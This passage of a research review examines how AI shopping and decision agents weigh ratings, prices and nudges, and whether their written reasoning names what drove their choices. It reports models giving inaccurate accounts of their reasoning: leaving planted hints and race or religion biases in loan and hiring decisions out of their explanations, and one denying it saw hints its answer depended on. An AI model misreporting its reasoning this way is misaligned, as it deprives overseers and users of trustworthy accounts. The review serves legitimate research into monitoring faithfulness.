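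The figures for o3 are the closest to take-the-best. In a smaller test with three products at a time, it favoured the highest-rated one by 98 points. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4's choices in the original pairs depended on ratings, prices and nudges to a similar degree, as we would expect if it were weighing them against each other.

### Raising the price until the agent switches

A researcher can tell a steep weighted sum from take-the-best only if the sum takes account of how much better a product is on each cue. To test for this, the researcher can raise the price of the higher-rated kettle from $45 towards $450 and see whether the agent ever switches to the other one.

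Cherep and colleagues varied the size of the differences between products for six models and found that size mattered little. Once a product was clearly cheaper, further price cuts made the agent only slightly more likely to choose it. They conclude that the agents respond mainly to which product is better, which fits take-the-best and tallying. But an agent that uses a weighted sum would also respond little to further price cuts if it already chose the cheaper product nearly every time.

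In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the size of the difference between products affected agents' choices. They showed agents a set of identical products in which one was slightly cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper product in more than 25% of trials when the discount was 1%, and much less often when it was 10%. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7% of trials. An agent following take-the-best would have chosen the better product however small the difference, unless it failed to notice the difference.

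The experiment in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) came closest to the test with the $450 kettle. The researchers showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a persuasive sentence to one. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, to find the price at which the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%. If two kettles both started at $40, GPT-4o would choose the one with this sentence more often until its price reached about $45.

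| Sentence | Chosen at equal price | Worth, as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product that was nearly out of stock more often than the one that nine out of ten buyers keep. But a small price increase made it stop choosing the scarce product. Counting choices only at equal prices would therefore wrongly rank scarcity as the stronger cue.

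An agent that used take-the-best would buy the best-seller at any price if it checked the sales claim first, or abandon it as soon as it cost a cent more if it checked the price first. GPT-4o did neither, so these results are evidence against it using the simple form of take-the-best.

A modified version could still fit, in which the agent takes the cheaper product if the prices differ by more than 13% and otherwise takes the one with the sales claim. Adding an expert's recommendation to the product with the sales claim wouldn't change the price difference at which the agent switches under this rule, but would raise it under a weighted sum. Buecheler and colleagues combined claims about popularity, expert approval and scarcity, and found that the effects were consistent with simple addition. This favours the weighted sum, but they tested combinations on only one model and six pairs of products,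 so moderate departures from addition are still possible.

Tests for simple rules also need to check whether an agent responds to price at all. Price had little effect on the choices of Amazon's Nova Micro. With no sales claim on either of two identical products, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10%. It also kept choosing the best-seller even at more than twice the price, which could be mistaken for take-the-best with popularity first.

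### Weighing price against quality

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) fitted weighted sums directly to models' choices. Four models, each in two settings, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. A weighted sum fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. Adding up the attributes with equal weights was 11% less accurate, and tallying was 17% less accurate. The comparison left out take-the-best, so the result shows that the attributes had unequal weights but not that the models combined them.

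This kind of weighing is a simple case of *utility maximisation*, with the weighted sum as the utility function. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, score a product with quality *q* and price *p* as

u = α_Q × q − α_P × p

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. They tested 12 models on 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price made models 15 points less likely to choose the premium version, and doubling the ratio of the qualities made them 44 points more likely to. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choices are consistent with utility maximisation.

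This is evidence against rules that ignore the size of a difference, at least in this setting. But many rules would pass the test, which mainly requires an agent to prefer lower prices and higher quality, and to respond more to larger differences. The experiment also described quality in words instead of star ratings, and an agent that weighs price against quality when it has to judge quality from a description might still go by the rating when there is one.

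Sun and colleagues also found that the wording around a choice had large effects. They tested a theory of human choice in which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making and then weigh price and quality accordingly. For example, people might treat a jar of jam as a luxury in a farm shop and as a staple in a convenience store. The researchers described some purchases as treats or upgrades and others as routine. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text suggested a treat.

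Several results fit the idea that models put a purchase into a category. The wording had its largest effects on products that could be either a luxury or a staple. Models were also more likely to choose the premium product after being shown eight indulgent purchases (74% of the time) than after eight routine ones (49%). The evidence was weaker for the theory's second step, in which seeing a purchase as a treat makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out other theories that predict the same choices.

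Their experiment is also the best evidence here about newer models, because it includes GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The ABxLab experiments used models from 2025 and earlier, so their exact figures may not apply to current agents. On average, the wording affected GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more than the much smaller Qwen 3 32B, so newer models aren't necessarily less sensitive to presentation. The measurements of sensitivity to price and quality exclude GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because the researchers couldn't obtain the probabilities these models assigned to each answer.

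The amount of reasoning may also matter. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final choice mainly when they set models to lower reasoning effort. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced or larger models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. So we can't predict which rule a model will use from its size alone.

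### Accepting the default

Some simple rules concern which information to look up. Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested models on a game that psychologists designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets with different numbers of prizes. The player knows how many points each prize is worth but has to pay to see how many a basket contains. The models responded far more strongly to nudges than people did, which sometimes improved their choices and sometimes worsened them. Models trained to reason at length sometimes came closer to human levels but required a lot of computation.

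*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes what eight models did. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without uncovering any cells. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, losing 2 points for each cell. When there was no nudge, it earned 143 points on average, less than the 150 expected from playing at random. People earned 161 and GPT-4o earned 163.

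In some games, the player could accept or decline a default basket, which was the one with the most prizes in total. People's earnings rose to 175 points, and four of the models earned exactly 179.54, most likely because they accepted the default every time. "Accept the default" was a profitable rule in this game, and even GPT-4o Mini, which had done worse than chance without a default, earned more with it than people did. The same rule would serve a buyer badly if a shop chose its defaults to sell the most expensive kettle.

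### Repeating what worked last time

A rule can also depend on the results of earlier choices. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B 100 times in a row. After each choice, the model learned what both options had paid. The researchers compared the choices with three fixed strategies:

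- *Recency* picks the option that paid more in the last round.
- *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a choice that made a gain and otherwise switches.
- *Best average* picks the option with the higher average payoff so far.

In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while option B lost 1 point 90% of the time and won 10 points 10% of the time. The table shows how often each strategy matched the models' choices when the models received the results as an ongoing conversation.

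| Strategy | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | 56% | 96% | 69% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 92% | 27% | 22% |
| Best average | 48% | 53% | 59% |

Option A paid zero, and option B usually produced a loss. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly always picked whichever option had paid more in the last round, which was usually A. GPT-4o mini mostly alternated between the two. A win-stay, lose-shift rule would also switch after almost every round, because neither zero nor a loss counts as a gain.

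In another task, exactly one option paid out in each round, so the recency rule and the win-stay, lose-shift rule always predicted the same choice, and each matched 100% of both models' choices. In the first task, putting the full history into every prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's match with win-stay, lose-shift from 92% to 44% and raised its match with recency to 76%.

The overall choice rates would have hidden these differences. In a third task, B usually won 1 point but lost 10 points 10% of the time, which made it slightly worse than A on average. People chose B 71% of the time and the models 74% to 90%, so both seemed to give too little weight to the rare loss. But the models avoided B right after a loss and had largely returned to it one round later. People reacted least about three rounds after a loss, then gradually became more cautious. Horowitz and Plonsky conclude that the similar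 averages come from different processes.

### Do the agents name the cues they use?

The ABxLab agents wrote down their thoughts and notes before each action. Cherep and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify which factors the agents mentioned in these records and which ones they gave as the reason for the purchase. The agents tended to mention the cues that had the largest measured effects. But the researchers wrote that the full rule, with rating first, then price, then nudges, was "difficult to see" in the records.

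A mention is weak evidence in this experiment because the agents had instructions to record all the information they might need. GPT-4o also labelled many of the reasons "other". The researchers warn that it may have misread some records, and they trust the agents' choices more than the agents' accounts of those choices.

Freedman and Toni had models choose an option and name the one attribute that mattered most. The models named the attribute with the largest contribution in the fitted weighted sum 61% of the time. In some of the mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally. When one attribute clearly contributed the most, the models named a different one only 11% of the time.

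The researchers then examined 314 mismatches by removing one attribute from the problem and asking again. The model's choice changed in 36% of cases when they removed the attribute it had named, and in 59% when they removed the one identified by the weighted sum. The models' answers were therefore somewhat related to their choices, but in these cases their past choices better predicted what would change their decision.

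## How often do explanations leave out what moved the choice?

When researchers plant a factor that changes a model's answer, the model's written reasoning omits that factor in anywhere from a tenth of cases to nearly all. The rate depends on the model, the kind of factor, what the researchers count as admitting an influence, and whether they read the full reasoning or only the final answer. People also misreport the causes of their choices, a problem psychologists were studying decades before language models existed.

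### People explaining their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

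Nisbett and Wilson also found that people cite causes that had no detectable effect. Students rated a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgments from what seems plausible, rather than observing them, and are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. On this account, students blamed the saw because noise seems likely to spoil a film, and people overlooked the position of the stockings because a place in a row doesn't seem like a reason to prefer a pair.

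Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking why. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for liking the face they had rejected, an error known as *choice blindness*.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) replies that the stockings experiment tests the wrong kind of knowledge, because people can be unaware that position was a cause of their decision and still know how they went about deciding. There is some evidence that people do know how they decide. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2023), people reported how much weight they had given each attribute of the options. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86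 across experiments. Between a third and a half also correctly identified their method of choosing, two to three times as many as would be expected by chance.

Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, tested whether people can describe their method well enough for someone else to reproduce their choices. About 1,500 people chose between pairs of lotteries. At a random point, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to describe how they had made their last five choices. Other people then tried to guess those choices, some with the description and some without. Both the writer and the guesser could earn $5 for a correct guess.

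Without the description, people guessed 53–56% of the choices correctly, little better than chance. The description raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for lotteries with two outcomes, 4.6 points for three outcomes and 12.0 points for ten. These figures exclude the pairs with the most obvious choices. Arrieta and Nielsen infer that people switch to simpler procedures that are easier to describe when a decision becomes complex. But even with ten outcomes, the guessers who had the description were wrong about a third of the time.

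The same test would work on an AI agent, but it shows only whether a description predicts the agent's choices. In the shop that sorts its kettles by rating, an agent that always bought the first kettle on the page would pass the test by saying "I go by the rating."

### The hint experiment

With a model, researchers can add a factor themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The usual experiment has four steps:

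1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these cases include reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions out of 100, and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 12 of those 30. The acknowledgment rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 questions are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer.

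Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added features to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as a supposed expert's suggestion. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls their result the founding demonstration that something in a prompt can systematically change a model's answers without ever appearing in its explanations.

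In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic then used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) gives their main figures in *Lie to Me*: when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a reasoning model in some cases wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer depended on one.

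Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

| What the hint claims | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
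| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

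DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic experiment. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than in the Anthropic experiment, that the model may have changed between the two, and that the judges applied different criteria. Neither figure can therefore be treated as DeepSeek-R1's general rate of omission. The type of hint can make an even larger difference. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

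Whether a model mentions a cue also depends on how openly the prompt states it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that even reasoning models often fail to mention cues that are not stated openly, and that they rarely mention subtle cues in images. This is a concern for shopping agents, because a kettle's place on the page is much less obvious than a sentence about a professor.

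The third step of the experiment assumes that the hint caused every switch, but a model that is unsure of its answer might have switched anyway. This matters most for hints that rarely change the answer. With the claim about an earlier conversation, the model switched to the hinted answer in 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. If it would have done so by chance in 2% of runs, the hint did not cause about 120 of the 650 switches. Leaving those out would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to about 44%, assuming none of them mentioned the hint. Researchers could estimate the chance rate by counting how often the model switches to a wrong answer that the hint did not suggest.

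### The reasoning and the final answer

Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. The figures above concern the thinking text, but a buyer may see only the answer. Young searched both for words connected to each hint, such as "professor". GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI, used these words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and 0.0% of its answers.

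In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same search covers 10,506 cases in which models followed a hint:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Thinking doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the thinking.

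A model can acknowledge a hint often in its reasoning but rarely in its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate when Claude Sonnet 4 judged its reasoning, but only 5.3% of its answers contained one of the keywords, compared with 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. The type of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor, they mentioned this in both the reasoning and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they used the stolen answer key, 62.7% of cases had a keyword in the reasoning but none in the answer.

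The keyword search is crude. The list for the earlier-conversation hint includes "consistent", and the list for the data tags includes "source". A model can easily use either word in thousands of words of reasoning about chemistry without referring to the hint, so the search probably overstates how often the thinking acknowledges it. (It can also miss a paraphrase in either text.)

The 0.0% for GPT-OSS-120B may also be less worrying than it looks. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a model that replies with little more than a letter omits its good reasons as well as the hint. A shopping agent that explains its purchase in a paragraph has more room to mention the rating, so leaving the rating out would be more telling.

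### Why two judges disagree

Young also judged the same 10,276 cases with a second method, which gave an overall acknowledgment rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. This method counted any explanation containing a set phrase, such as "the professor suggested", as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three language models judged the rest.

The phrase search checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 checks whether the reasoning says the answer depended on it. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the reasoning presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

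This difference matters most for the professor hint, where the two-stage method found acknowledgments in 97.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 found them in 53.9%. The two agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases. The two-stage method alone found an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone found one in 2.

Two judges will agree on some cases by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

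Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected if they judged independently. For the professor hint, pₒ is 0.565. Since the judges label 97.3% and 53.9% of cases "acknowledged", pₑ is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537. Kappa is therefore 0.06, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For the grader hint, kappa is 0.42.

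The choice of judge also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the two-stage method but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third with the same switch.

Young considers both readings defensible and recommends reporting the range. A mention is enough to alert a reviewer to a suspicious hint in the prompt, but someone who wants to know what determined the answer needs the stricter standard. The model's answer switched to B when the hint appeared, so "I also arrive at B" is misleading about why the model chose B, even though the explanation mentions the professor.

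Young had no human labels to check either method against, so we don't know how closely they match the judgment of human readers. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a smaller model, against their own labels, and it agreed with them 80% of the time. But only 36% of the explanations it flagged as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of those that did. For example, if 16 explanations out of 100 mention the hint, a judge like this finds 5 of them, misses 11 and wrongly flags 9 others. It still agrees with the human labels on 80 explanations, mostly because it correctly leaves 75 that never mention the hint unflagged.

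### Why models leave the factor out

One explanation is rationalisation, where the model settles on an answer and then writes a case for it. Consistent with this, internal activations sometimes reveal an answer before the written reasoning reaches it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested for rationalisation by altering or removing the reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), they took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was written after the fact. But a model may also keep its answer because the question was easy enough to answer without reasoning.

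Zaman and Srivastava ran a similar test on reasoning that had omitted a hint, replacing all of it with three dots. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their settings, and 60% of the time in one. So the reasoning sometimes affected the answer, although in most cases the model reached the same answer without it.

Another explanation is that the factor slightly influences many steps of the reasoning. A model comparing kettles makes many small choices about which feature to discuss and how much weight to give it. Suppose it makes eleven remarks, each equally likely to favour Kettle A or Kettle B, and buys the kettle with more remarks in its favour. It will buy Kettle A half the time. If a high rating raises the chance that each remark favours Kettle A from 50% to 60%, the model will buy Kettle A 75% of the time. No single remark looks out of place, and none has to mention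 the rating.

To see how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and reasoning from different runs. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

The "new reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, and it doesn't mention the hint. In the kettle shop, suppose an agent buys Kettle A 40% of the time without a badge. If we add a "top pick" badge but keep the agent's original reasoning, this rises to 55%, so the direct effect is 15 points. If we remove the badge but paste in the reasoning the agent wrote after seeing it, the agent buys Kettle A 60% of the time, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

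For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when data tags revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked it. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the reasoning is not purely written after the fact. It is hard to conclude more than that, because a good rationalisation would also pass this test. Text that argues for Kettle A is likely to make a model that reads it favour Kettle A, whether or not the decision was made before the text was written.

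Sometimes the reasoning clearly didn't lead to the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many models reason correctly and then abruptly change their answer. They suggest treating these changes as a sign of a hidden influence. This method would miss an influence that works gradually.

Training may also reward tidy explanations. Young hypothesises that models learn not to mention hints in their answers because training rewards only the answer, where admitting to a hint might look suspicious. This would require some part of the training to reward how the answer reads as well as whether it is correct, for example by using ratings from people who prefer confident, well-argued replies. Young compared finished models and didn't vary their training, so the hypothesis remains untested.

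Models may leave out the factor simply because mentioning it doesn't help them answer. Written reasoning helps a model when it records an intermediate result or recalls a useful fact. Repeating that a professor likes answer C does neither, because the prompt already includes it. This would also explain why models discuss the stolen answer key so often, since they have to decide whether to use it. Young suggests instead that safety training encourages models to flag wrongdoing. The acknowledgment rates fit both explanations.

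A model may also leave a factor out simply because no explanation covers everything. Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that, if so, the hint should turn up when the model explains itself several times. They generated *n* explanations for each question, of which *c* mentioned the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations would mention it:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* explanations from *n*. With 16 explanations, this chance came close to 90% for one small model and the professor hint. It stayed below 50% for the other two small models, and it barely rose with the other hints.

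A model can score nearly 90% on this measure while omitting the hint from most of its explanations, and a buyer normally reads only one. If each explanation has a 12% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is 1 − 0.88¹⁶, or 87%. Lack of space doesn't seem to fully explain the omissions, because in the Anthropic experiment, reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

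These explanations can be true at the same time. A high rating could nudge an agent's reasoning towards Kettle A, and the agent could leave the rating out of its final answer because its training favoured answers that discuss the product itself.

### When the reasoning has to do the work

When a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, the model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out. Harder tasks require more computation, and a model does only a limited amount for each word it writes, so it usually has to write out a long calculation for later steps to use the earlier ones. Some researchers therefore expect reasoning to be informative on hard tasks even if it omits simple hints. Young cites the evaluator METR as arguing that thinking text can be informative even when it isn't faithful. An agent that needed a complicated plan to cheat a buyer would probably have to write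 much of it down.

A model doesn't need to write down a simple decision rule to follow it. Comparing two numbers, such as 4.7 and 4.5, takes one step, so an agent can do it without writing out any reasoning, even if it writes at length about everything else.

A simple rule can also influence a calculation that the agent needs. Suppose a buyer asks for whichever of two kettles is cheaper in the long run. Kettle A costs $45 and needs no filters, while Kettle B costs $32 and needs $6 of filters a year. Kettle B is cheaper over two years, at $44, but Kettle A is cheaper over five, when Kettle B costs $62. If Kettle A has the higher rating, an agent that leans towards higher-rated kettles might choose to calculate over five years. Its arithmetic would be correct and its answer would depend on that arithmetic, but it would have chosen the number of years, and therefore the kettle, because of the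 rating.

A reviewer could catch this by changing the ratings and checking whether the agent still uses a five-year period in its calculation, but not by reading the arithmetic more carefully.

### From a planted hint to a learned rule

A planted hint is a sentence in the prompt. Researchers know what it says, so they can search for it in the reasoning, and they can remove it to see whether the answer changes. With a rule learned in training, the ratings are in the prompt, but nothing there says "check the rating first", so the agent has no sentence to repeat. At best, the hint experiment measures whether a model reports a cue, and an agent can do that without stating its rule. (Asking a model directly about weights it has learned is a different test.)

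Hints are also unusual cues because they point to wrong answers and some involve cheating, which gives a model something to comment on. A star rating is a legitimate reason to buy a kettle. An agent might mention it more readily because it has no reason to hide it, or less readily because the choice seems too ordinary to explain. We therefore can't use the 69.7% from Young's experiment to estimate how often a shopping agent would name the rating that decided its purchase.

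The hint experiment is more useful for estimating how much we can learn from an omission. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the rating decided a purchase, and then read an explanation that doesn't mention it. If agents omit a deciding factor 30% of the time and an irrelevant one 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. If they instead omit a deciding factor 75% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the chance falls only to 45%, so we have learned almost nothing from the omission.

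In another part of the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues examined something closer to a learned rule, because reinforcement learning had made the model use hints more often. According to Young, the model acknowledged this in less than 2% of cases. But the researchers had planted the hints and knew what to look for. If an agent has learned its own rule from a million purchase records, someone must identify the deciding factor before anyone can calculate how often the agent's explanations omit it.

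## How can unstated factors be found when nobody knows what to look for?

Researchers can have one language model suggest factors that might influence another model's decisions and test each suggestion by editing the inputs. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this process and found 52 cases in which a factor shifted a model's decisions but the model rarely mentioned it. The method suits decisions with many similar inputs, such as loan applications. It tests factors one at a time, so it doesn't show how a model combines them.

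### Testing a factor that someone suspects

Researchers test a single factor with a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one input that differ only in that factor. Economists have long measured discrimination this way, by sending employers pairs of invented résumés with different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidates for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, picked candidates with distinctively White names for a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured distinctively Black names. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

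Those models answered with one word, so they gave no reasoning to check. Karvonen and Marks (2025) also looked at models' reasoning in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They varied the race and gender that résumés signalled, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the prompt included details about a real employer, such as Meta's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. When commercial models reasoned before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, so a model that passes one test may fail a slightly different one.

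Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning about 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender.

Both studies began with race and gender, which auditors already know to check. Few would think to test whether a loan applicant's formal writing style affects the decision.

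### Having a model propose the factors

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés for a technical job at Meta, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the applicant. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each group.
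2. Show these 30 inputs to OpenAI's o3 and ask which features might sway a biased person. For each feature, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing it.
3. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follow both instructions to make a counterfactual pair from each input.
4. Have GPT-5.2 check a sample of the pairs, and discard the factor if too many of them also differ in some other way that matters.
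5. Discard factors that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses to unedited inputs.
6. Collect the model's decisions on both versions of each input. Discard the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.
7. Test whether the factor shifted the decisions. If the answer is unclear, repeat the last two steps with more inputs.

A factor that survives all seven steps is an *unverbalized bias*. This means that adding the factor changes the decision in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and that the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

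### Is the effect more than chance?

The first part of the definition relies on McNemar's test. Suppose a model sees 2,500 loan applications, each in one version that gives the applicant a minority religion and one that gives a majority religion. These counts are invented:

| | Approves majority version | Rejects majority version |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves minority version** | 1,400 | 224 |
| **Rejects minority version** | 131 | 745 |

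The model approves the minority version 93 more times than the majority version, an effect of 93/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. The 2,145 pairs with matching decisions don't contribute to this difference, so the test ignores them. If religion had no effect, each of the other 355 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, the test calculates

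z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 93/√355, or about 4.9. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments.

Testing many factors produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 irrelevant factors would produce about five. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors tested. With 100 factors, each must be significant at the 0.05% level, which requires a z-score of about 3.5.

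Checking the results repeatedly also increases the risk of a false positive, so the procedure uses a rule from clinical trials that requires much stronger evidence early on. After a fraction *t* of the inputs, the required z is about 3.5/√t, which is 7 a quarter of the way through. The procedure also abandons a factor if it has less than a 1% chance of eventually passing. Together these rules saved about a third of the cost. The whole study cost roughly $5,000, or $97 for each bias found.

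### What the models left out

The table shows some of the results.

| Favoured | Task | Model | Effect (points) | Cited when the decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Correct English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 | 11.8% |
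| Female applicant | Admissions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 10.9% |

In one pair of applications, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 applied for a motorcycle loan. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the income as a sign of possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

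Of the 52 biases, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all of these favoured women or minorities. Some were counted more than once. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's four gender biases in hiring come from differently worded versions of the same factor. The other six concerned correct English, formal tone and fluent Spanish, and are better evidence that the method can find something an auditor wouldn't have thought of.

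The researchers discarded most of the factors because the models cited them. After the quality check, 321 of the factors proposed by o3 remained across the three tasks, giving 1,926 combinations of factor and model for the six models other than Grok 4.1 Fast. They discarded 875 of these because the model often cited the factor on unedited inputs, and another 679 because it cited the factor when its decision changed. Only 49 counted as unverbalized biases. But the researchers never tested whether the factors in the first 875 combinations affected any decisions, so we can't tell how many of those citations were accurate.

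A factor can also be unstated in one task and stated in another. Correct English had a much larger effect in hiring (21.5 points in a follow-up test) than in lending, but the model cited it 79% of the time in hiring, so it didn't count as unverbalized there.

Training a model to reason at length made little difference in the loan task. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct started from the same base model, and only QwQ-32B had this training, but each had three unverbalized biases. In hint experiments, however, Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged the hint 59% of the time and other models 7%. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily report an explicit hint than a preference it learned in training.

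### Edits that change more than one thing

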